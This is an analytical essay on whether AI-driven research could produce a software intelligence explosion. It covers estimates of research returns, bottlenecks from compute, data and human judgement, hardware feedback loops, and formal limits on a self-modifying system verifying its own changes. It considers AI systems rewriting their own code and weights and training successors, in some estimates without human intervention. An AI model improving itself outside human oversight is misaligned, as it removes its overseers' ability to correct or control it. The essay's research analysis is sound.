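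If efficiency improved mainly because developers kept using more computing, software progress might nearly stop once hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that developers expected to have more computing each year and so had little reason to look for methods other than those that worked well at large scale. AI systems with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives, and might find methods that get more out of small training runs. The historical data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because computing power grew throughout the period.

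Research input is just as hard to measure. Tadepalli measures it by staff at the leading companies, but notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that growth rate with the same figure for efficiency would raise *r* from 1.07 to about 4.4. If computing for experiments also counts as a research input, total input grows about 3.2-fold a year and *r* falls to 0.8. Staff at the leading companies seem a better guide to progress in the most advanced models than staff across the sector, though those companies also use ideas that other people publish.

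A headcount also gives every researcher equal weight. Epoch's study of image recognition, for example, counted the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. If the field expanded by attracting less experienced people, useful research input grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

Eth and Davidson's figure differs from the others because it includes judgements about what the data leave out. They give the most weight to Epoch's estimate for image recognition, which has a central value of 1.4. They think improvements after the main training run, such as better harnesses, might double *r*, and that new abilities, which efficiency data do not fully capture, might double it again. They settle on a range of 1 to 4 and stress how uncertain it is. The allowances are reasonable in principle, since a model that can do something new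 may be worth more than a more efficient version of an old one. But each allowance changes *r* by more than most of the differences between the central estimates in the table, and neither was measured directly.

Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are weaker than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

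### Whether past returns will continue

Even a perfect estimate of *r* for the past decade might not apply to an AI that improves itself. Hardware grew quickly throughout that period, and Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing may have given researchers new easy discoveries to make, because they could invent methods for a scale nobody had used before. If hardware were fixed, researchers would stop getting these new opportunities. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range for *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, and give a software intelligence explosion a probability of between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI can already do all AI research and that people do not intervene.

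The lower end of their range applies if progress depends on large experiments. The upper end applies if better prompts and harnesses can produce large gains, because improving them takes little computing power. That would favour recursive task optimisation, though Ord expects the gains from changing the harness alone to run out.

*r* must eventually fall, whatever its present value. There must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and *r* is zero at that limit because further research would achieve nothing. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think that the first AI able to do all AI research will be close to that limit. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and the age of thirty, while developers in early 2025 were using almost 10²⁶ to train the largest models. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training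 could become about a hundred times as efficient, or between six and seven doublings.

That comparison leaves out the evolutionary process that produced the brain and relies on a rough estimate of how much computing a brain does. It still gives some support to premise 4, that the gains do not run out early. Eth and Davidson add that if AI can do all the research sooner, people will have used up less of the remaining improvement by then, so *r* is more likely to still be above 1.

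The estimates also assume that AI systems doing research would face the same diminishing returns as people. A METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that returns diminish faster for present systems. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

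A loop that relied on these agents would use up the improvements they could find and then stall, even if *r* was well above 1 for human researchers. But the results come from a single run on a single task, and a more capable agent might find improvements that they missed. The experiment is better evidence about the limits of one generation of AI than about whether each new generation can extend those limits.

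### A threshold of 15% for each point of capability

Most estimates of *r* describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests into one score. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%.

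The calculation starts by supposing that AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. Based on how the index has risen with the computing used in training, this would add about 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that increase would make research about 1% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues take *r* to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% increase in research effort therefore produces about 1% more efficiency, which is just enough to keep the loop going at a constant rate. If each point a model scores adds more than 15% to research productivity, progress accelerates even if staff and hardware don't grow. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

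They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. At that rate, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to only about 0.6% more research effort, so the loop would not sustain itself.

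The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also measures how much faster people feel they work, and because research depends on experiments and computing as well as labour, research as a whole should speed up by less. The survey does not quite match the 16-point gap either, because the engineers were describing their work around the time of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The first two problems suggest that the true average is below 9%, which would put it further from the threshold.

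However, an average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe each point now adds more than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the fourfold gain was real but came entirely from the last 8 of the 16 points. Each of those 8 points would have raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 would still be 9%.

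The threshold depends on *r*. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a tenfold estimate for AI software as a whole, which they attribute to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the estimate of 9% exceeds. If *r* were 0.83, the figure for chess, the threshold would rise to about 19%.

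Growth in research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI contributed little to that effort in the period their efficiency data cover. Its contribution has since grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency growth has not sped up, *r* is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed and the threshold is higher.

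The figure of 0.065 points has a similar weakness, because it is based on the assumption that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in training compute. The evidence that many improvements depend on scale casts doubt on this assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the result as a very rough indication that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they do not rule out that it soon will. To get better evidence, they ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and suggest randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output.

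## Work that AI cannot do and resources it cannot multiply

Most estimates of *r* treat research as a single activity, but a research project needs many kinds of work, as well as computing power and data. AI might multiply some of these without affecting the others. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. For example, a restaurant that hires ten times as many cooks but keeps the same two ovens will not serve ten times as many meals.

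### Baumol's effect

Suppose an experiment costs $50 in programming and $50 in the time researchers spend deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes programming ten times cheaper, the experiment costs $55, and the researchers' time makes up 91% of that instead of half. If programming becomes ten times cheaper again, the cost falls only to $50.50.

This is an example of Baumol's effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When some parts of a process improve quickly and others don't, the slow parts take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast the whole process improves. According to Tadepalli, this is why the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth.

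The slow parts matter less if other work can make up for them. For example, if researchers have no time to choose their experiments carefully, AI might run more experiments and analyse each one more thoroughly. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If *σ* is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If it is between 0 and 1, extra work helps, but only up to a limit. If it is 1 or more, there is no limit.

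Tadepalli derives a formula for the ceiling. If people must still do a share *h* of research tasks and AI labour on all the others is unlimited, research can go at most

1 / *h*^(1/(1 − *σ*))

times as fast as it would with the human researchers alone.

| *σ* | Ceiling if half of tasks stay human | Ceiling if a tenth stay human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
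| 0.61 | 5.9 times | about 370 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | about 760,000 times |

The top row matches Amdahl's law. When AI takes over half the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people and goes twice as fast. The values in the other rows are higher because unlimited work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

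Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. Such models base their figures on how easily machines replace workers across whole economies. Research might be quite different, and small differences in *σ* matter a great deal. If a tenth of tasks stay human, then depending on *σ*, the ceiling could be too low for what most people would call an explosion, or so high that some other limit would apply long before it.

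### Why AI must become both more capable and more efficient

Tadepalli distinguishes progress in AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from progress in its efficiency, or how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. He then asks whether the two together could produce a software intelligence explosion.

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough compute to run AI that does as much work as 1,000 researchers on the tasks it can do. The table shows how many human researchers it would take to match the company's total output, according to Tadepalli's formula with *σ* at 0.61.

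| | AI labour worth 1,000 researchers | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 430 | 550 |
| AI can do nine tenths of the tasks | 1,100 | 6,800 |

If AI becomes ten times as efficient but can still do only half of the tasks, output rises by just over a quarter, because the tasks left to humans limit the total. If AI learns to do nine tenths of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, output rises to 1,100 and then stops, because the company has the equivalent of only 1,100 researchers and spreading the same compute over more tasks doesn't add any. If AI improves in both ways, output rises about sixteenfold.

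An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns must be above 1. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, the figure in the earlier table of estimates of *r*. At that rate, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time cumulative research doubles, slightly more than the doubling it needs.

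Tadepalli's estimate for capability is 3.45, which seems much safer. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by the human tasks about elevenfold. But no one has a full list of AI research tasks, so he has to infer the share that AI can do from METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. He then uses the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people do half of the work now, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

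The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had included every task longer than one hour, the figure would have been about 30%. The assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI is also doubtful. A researcher may choose between two projects in ten minutes, and that choice may still be harder for AI than a week of programming. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, so they provide little evidence about such decisions.

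When Tadepalli varied his inputs at random in 200,000 simulations, both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In 37%, only the efficiency return fell short. In 7%, only the capability return did, and in the remaining 7%, both did.

The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development, and he says such data can't support a precise probability. The result also depends heavily on efficiency growth, and measurements of that growth differ. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

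The simulations are also limited by what the model leaves out. The only compute in it runs AI workers, so AI never has to wait for an experiment or a training run. This probably makes an explosion look too easy. But the model may understate the value of AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions, because this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency. The model also assumes that some tasks always need people, so it doesn't cover AI that can do all of the research.

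### Compute for experiments

AI researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works, and tests use compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Labour might therefore grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same.

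In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out this objection in economic terms and then argues against it. He treats research as a combination of labour and compute, weighted equally. The last column of the table below shows his figures for unlimited labour, or figures based on them, and the middle column applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in labour.

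| *σ* between labour and compute | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Research speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |

The ceilings are half as high as those in Tadepalli's model for the same *σ*, because researchers there can move to the tasks that AI can't do, but here no compute can be moved from elsewhere.

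Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. If that estimate applies, even unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress only about six times as fast. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible, because a company with enough good researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. A washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent. He also points out that the manufacturing data typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold change.

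Davidson replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many trial models of a given ability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and the largest models use whatever compute is available. Davidson responds that the world can run far fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years ago, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a strict compute bottleneck, but the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, and their extra work might have hidden a weaker bottleneck.

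Davidson concludes that *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so limited compute would probably not stop an explosion early on but might later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. The estimate relies on his judgement about what researchers could do with abundant labour, since nobody has tested this.

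In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* directly. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as salaries rose relative to the price of compute. If labour and compute are easy to substitute for each other, a company should use much more of whichever becomes relatively cheaper.

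When they counted all research compute, they estimated *σ* at 2.58. At that value, a company whose salaries double relative to the price of compute would use about six times as much compute per employee. A limited supply of compute would not put a ceiling on progress, and an explosion would depend on whether AI labour grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chips became cheaper over the period, but the largest models grew so much that each large experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that people could not replace the experiments.

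If *σ* is close to zero, extra AI labour soon stops helping. Progress could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier without extra research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices another way.

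The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but that other results may not hold at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then comparing how much progress they make. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much faster research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

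Eth and Davidson also treat the time large experiments take, including months-long training runs, as a second major obstacle, alongside the limit on how many experiments can run at once. Developers could avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

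### Data

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, and improvements in AI don't make people write it any faster. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply is on track to be too small to support even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

AI can get around a shortage of data where it can check its own work. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most progress in algorithms has come from getting more out of each example, which has the same effect as adding data. If they are right, better software would relieve shortages of both data and compute.

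Self-generated data should work better for AI research than for most other fields. An AI can change a training program, run a short test and see whether the result improves. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow, and the results may be noisy. The need for data is therefore a stronger objection to premise 5, that the same methods work on any human process, than to an acceleration confined to AI software.

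### Human judgement and "lossy" self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter *Interconnects*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. He calls the process lossy because he thinks friction will use up much of the gain at each stage. He expects "the trend line of progress to be more linear than exponential".

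One of Lambert's reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can reduce a model's errors on a particular test, but a more accurate model is not always more useful. The best researchers have to improve many things at once. Lambert says that in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of AI models, and says it never changed his job.

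He also doubts that companies can make good use of very large numbers of agents. A researcher who gives separate tasks to three or four agents can get much more done. Fewer people can keep thirty or forty busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, people at the top of each company decide which projects receive scarce money and chips, which Lambert expects to remain a minor source of friction.

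The point about 300 tasks is an objection to human managers, but recursive task optimisation would have an AI system do the managing. Lambert anticipates this reply and thinks the AI would soon have the same problem. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, so the system might hand out 300 tasks that contain only thirty distinct ideas. Better management could remove the duplicates, but finding another 270 ideas would require models whose ideas differ more from one another, or a model with better judgement about what to try.

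Evidence on whether AI can acquire that judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Good judgement could speed up AI research a great deal. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the answer is roughly right, judgement will be a serious bottleneck until AI has it, and progress will then speed up greatly.

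Lambert bases his case mostly on his experience of building AI models. That experience is relevant because he knows about difficulties that are left out when research labour is modelled as a single number. He can't show from experience that these difficulties are permanent, and he doesn't claim that they rule out dramatic change. He accepts that AI could still become able to replace most remote workers, and objects mainly to the idea that progress will then take off by itself.

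### Growth spurts

A bottleneck may have little effect at first, so a growth spurt can initially look just like the start of an intelligence explosion. The spurt ends when some part of AI development that AI has not improved limits overall progress.

For example, suppose developing an AI requires two processes, one that uses 90 units of compute and another that uses 10. In each round of research, AI halves the compute needed for the larger process but can't improve the smaller one. The first round takes 12 months, and later rounds get shorter in proportion to the total compute needed.

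| Round | Length | Efficiency at the end, compared with the start | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.8 times | 5% |
| 2 | 6.6 months | 3.1 times | 8% |
| 3 | 3.9 months | 4.7 times | 12% |
| 4 | 2.6 months | 6.4 times | 13% |
| 5 | 1.9 months | 7.8 times | 11% |
| 6 | 1.5 months | 8.8 times | 8% |
| 7 | 1.4 months | 9.3 times | 5% |

Efficiency can never exceed ten times its starting level, because the smaller process always requires 10 units. Progress still speeds up for the first 25 months, so extending the curve from that point would wrongly predict enormous gains. By the seventh round, growth is back to its original rate, even though AI still halves the number of units the larger process requires each round and takes much less time to do it.

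A new spurt will begin if AI also learns to improve the smaller process. A long acceleration could consist of many such spurts, as long as AI learns to handle each new bottleneck soon enough. Tadepalli's condition on capability similarly requires the set of tasks that only people can do to keep shrinking fast enough for overall progress to keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new architectures, the basic structures of AI models, because testing one properly takes many. To tell a spurt from a lasting acceleration, one would therefore want to know whether the more resource-intensive parts of AI development are improving too.

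### Buying chips and designing better ones

We have so far assumed that the supply of chips is fixed. This is reasonable over a few months, but over several years AI could help to increase the supply. A company that develops a better model can earn more from it and spend the money on chips, which it can use to develop a still better model. AI might also design better chips and help factories produce more of them.

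Cunningham and colleagues add up such loops by giving each one a strength, which measures how much further improvement each 1% of improvement produces. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths total more than 1, so the software loop doesn't have to reach 1 by itself. On their rough figures, its strength is about 0.6, and the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.4. Nobody has a good estimate of how strong the economic loops are.

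Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loops can operate within a single company, and that this is already happening. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. If they do so because they expect AI to improve, the growth in chips depends partly on their confidence, and a loss of confidence could stop that growth even if the models were still getting better.

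A single company can also buy chips more easily than the industry as a whole, because it can outbid its rivals for existing chips if it earns more than they do. If all the companies earn more, they will bid up the price until factories can increase production.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish explosions by which parts of AI development feed back into themselves:

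- a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves only software;
- an AI-technology intelligence explosion, in which it also improves the technology of chips;
- a full-stack intelligence explosion, in which it also increases the production of chips.

They think any one of the three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production) could drive accelerating progress by itself. If the software loop levels off or never starts, the other two could still cause an explosion. It would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, and they suggest that effective compute might rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude.

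Past returns to hardware research give this some support, since estimates of *r* were much higher for chips than for AI software. According to Chan and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The finding does not show whether automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

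The hardware loops are slower because each round involves making physical things. A developer can use a better program almost immediately, while a better chip helps only after a factory has produced it in large numbers. Chan and colleagues say hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. AI could shorten the design work, but builders would still have to build the factory and install its machines, at least until robots could do the work faster.

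Suppose that a round of software improvement takes three months and makes AI 10% better, so that twelve rounds in three years make it about 3.1 times as good. If a round of hardware improvement takes the whole three years, it has to triple performance to match the software gains. Hardware could still matter more in the end if the software gains shrank. In Davidson's model, doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of research at every value of *σ*, so each new supply of chips could restart a software loop that had stalled for lack of experiments.

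## Whether a system can know that a change to itself is an improvement

The growth models in the earlier sections assume that each round of research leaves an AI better than before. A real system has to find out whether a change to itself helps, and if it judges badly, it could end up worse after many rounds. This is the main difficulty for premise 2, that improving its own task management is a task the system can do. Some kinds of change are much easier to judge than others.

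### Four ways to improve

An AI system can improve itself in four ways:

- edit its own code or instructions, as Claude did when it edited the loop that was rewriting Bun;
- change its own weights, for example by training further on new examples;
- train a successor, a new model with its own weights;
- improve the organisation that builds successors, for example by changing how a company chooses its experiments.

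Edits to code and instructions are the easiest to judge. A harness is mostly text, so the system can read all of it, change one line, run the old and new versions on the same tasks, and restore the old version if the new one does worse.

Changes to a model's weights are harder to judge, because nobody can tell what a change will do by looking at the numbers. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that a model has far more weights than it could take in at once as text. They find no established evidence that any model in use can inspect and control its own weights. A system could still train itself on new examples without understanding the result. But training that improves its medical summaries might damage its programming, and the system would discover this only by testing its programming too.

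A system that trains a successor can compare the two models, but only after months of training, so a developer can make few attempts. The new model may also differ from the old one in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which decisions helped.

Changes to an organisation are the hardest to judge, because the organisation can't repeat the same period without the change. If a company lets an AI choose its experiments and progress speeds up over the next year, the cause might be the AI's choices, new chips or a few good hires.

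### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets the strictest standard of evidence. It describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program works on an ordinary problem, such as controlling a robot. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.

The proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, how it receives rewards and any known facts about its surroundings. When the searcher proves that making a particular rewrite now will bring more expected reward than leaving the program unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite. It can replace any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher.

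The machine compares a rewrite with keeping its current program, which would continue searching, so it doesn't simply take the first gain it finds. Suppose it has 100 hours left, earns one point an hour, and needs an hour to install any rewrite, during which it earns nothing. A rewrite that doubles its hourly earnings but erases the proof searcher would bring a total of 198 points. If the searcher would need nine hours to find a rewrite that triples the original rate, waiting for it would bring 279 points. The machine can make the first rewrite only if it proves that waiting would bring less. Schmidhuber shows that every rewrite the machine makes is therefore the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial search method.

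In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites even with unlimited time, and that a realistic machine will also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Gödel's limit doesn't worry him, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt useful changes without proof. Sumner had a large set of tests for the Rust version of Bun, but no proof that it would work.

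The axioms are a bigger practical problem. To use a Gödel machine for the hospital's literature reviews, someone would have to write axioms that describe doctors, patients and medical journals precisely enough to derive which instructions produce better summaries. The axioms can include probabilities, so they need not predict everything with certainty. But if the axioms are wrong, the machine may validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

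### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with perfect axioms, a system that acts only on proofs has trouble trusting a successor that works the same way. The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns proof systems, sets of axioms and rules of reasoning, that are strong enough for arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove this sentence about some statement P:

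"If this system can prove P, then P is true."

According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself.

Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system to which Löb's theorem applies therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

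Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another, in a repeating pattern. *Tiling agents*, a short LessWrong article, explains that trust between such agents would mean that each can prove the next one's conclusions true.

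Imagine a robot that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor with the same rule and the same axioms, and reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe.
2. If the successor has proved an action safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The robot can prove step 1 by examining the successor's code. But the successor uses the robot's own proof system, so step 2 requires the robot to prove that everything this system proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. The robot therefore can't approve a successor exactly as careful as itself. It could check each of the successor's proofs separately, but then the successor could act no faster than the robot could check them.

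One way around this is to give the robot an extra axiom, that whatever its successor's proof system proves is true. The successor doesn't have that axiom, so it can approve only an agent with an even weaker proof system. A robot that starts with ten such axioms, one for each level, can approve a chain of ten generations, each with weaker logic than the last, which makes this approach a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

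The obstacle is serious only for systems that demand certainty. Mathematicians use arithmetic even though they can't prove from within it that it is consistent. Zhang and colleagues mention research by Christiano and others that partly avoids the problem by using probabilities instead of proof.

Proofs could still be useful for narrower questions. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that systems that inspect and modify themselves should have to attach proofs to their modifications, so that people can establish properties of the whole system. For example, a proof might show that no new version can delete patients' records, which would be valuable even if nobody could prove that the new version writes better summaries.

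A proof-based system can also have the opposite problem of too little reason to act now. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a "procrastination paradox", in which a system finds that making a change later is just as good as making it immediately. It can reason the same way every day and never make the change. Any small disadvantage to waiting would give it a reason to act, so this problem looks easier to fix than the problem of trust.

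### Judging a smarter successor

A further problem is that the older system can't predict what a more intelligent successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They named the problem after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found it hard to write about characters much more intelligent than himself.

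People have solved a limited version of this problem. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to play as well as it did. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that they still had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible moves.

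Deep Blue's programmers had two advantages that a self-improving AI may lack. They had written its search procedure, whereas nobody fully understands what a trained model's weights do. Chess also has rules that settle who won, so a weak player can recognise a strong program by watching it beat strong opponents. An AI could judge a smarter successor the same way if the successor wrote faster programs or proved theorems that a simple checker could verify. It would have more trouble judging a successor's advice to abandon a promising line of research, because the advice might look equally strange whether it was good or bad.

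### What tests leave uncertain

Most systems that modify themselves rely on tests to judge changes. Zhang and colleagues report that practical designs have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical estimates. An imperfect test can still be useful, but small error rates matter a great deal when a system tries many changes.

Suppose a system tries 100 changes to itself, and its test accepts 90% of those that help. Each accepted change makes the system 5% better if it is helpful and 3% worse if it is harmful. The result depends on how many of the changes help and how many harmful ones the test accepts.

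| Changes that help | Harmful changes the test accepts | System after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 20% | 10% worse |
| 10 in 100 | 5% | 35% better |
| 2 in 100 | 5% | 6% worse |

In the top row, the system keeps nine helpful changes and eighteen harmful ones. A stricter test turns the loss into a large gain. But if good ideas become harder to find, as in the bottom row, even the stricter test is not good enough, because the system gets worse unless the test accepts fewer than about 3% of the harmful changes. Diminishing returns therefore slow a loop down and also mean that it needs a better test to keep improving.

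Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* that a model's answers improve when it checks its own reasoning, as long as the checker's errors stay within certain bounds. Checking individual answers is simpler than judging a new version of a system, but the proof shows that a system's judgement of its own work can be imperfect and still be useful.

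Repeated testing can also make luck look like improvement. Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and it creates 1,000 variants of itself that are no better. If each variant answers the same 200 questions, the best will typically score around 80% by chance. A system that keeps the highest scorer will measure a gain of about ten percentage points, though it hasn't improved. New questions would reveal the error, so the system needs tests that it hasn't already used to choose between variants.

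A good score may also fail to show whether a version can improve further. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and their potential to improve themselves. For example, one agent might score 50% and have descendants that never do better, while another scores 45% and has descendants that reach 60%. Testing only the two agents would favour the wrong one. To choose correctly, a system would have to estimate how well each agent's descendants will perform, which takes longer and adds uncertainty.

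Tests of whole projects are slower still. A system can find out within minutes whether a program runs, but may need a year to find out whether a new way of planning year-long projects works. A more intelligent system could probably design better shortcuts, such as tests on smaller projects, but it would then have to show that success on small projects predicts success on large ones.

### Better at what?

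The results also depend on which abilities the test measures. Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. He asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

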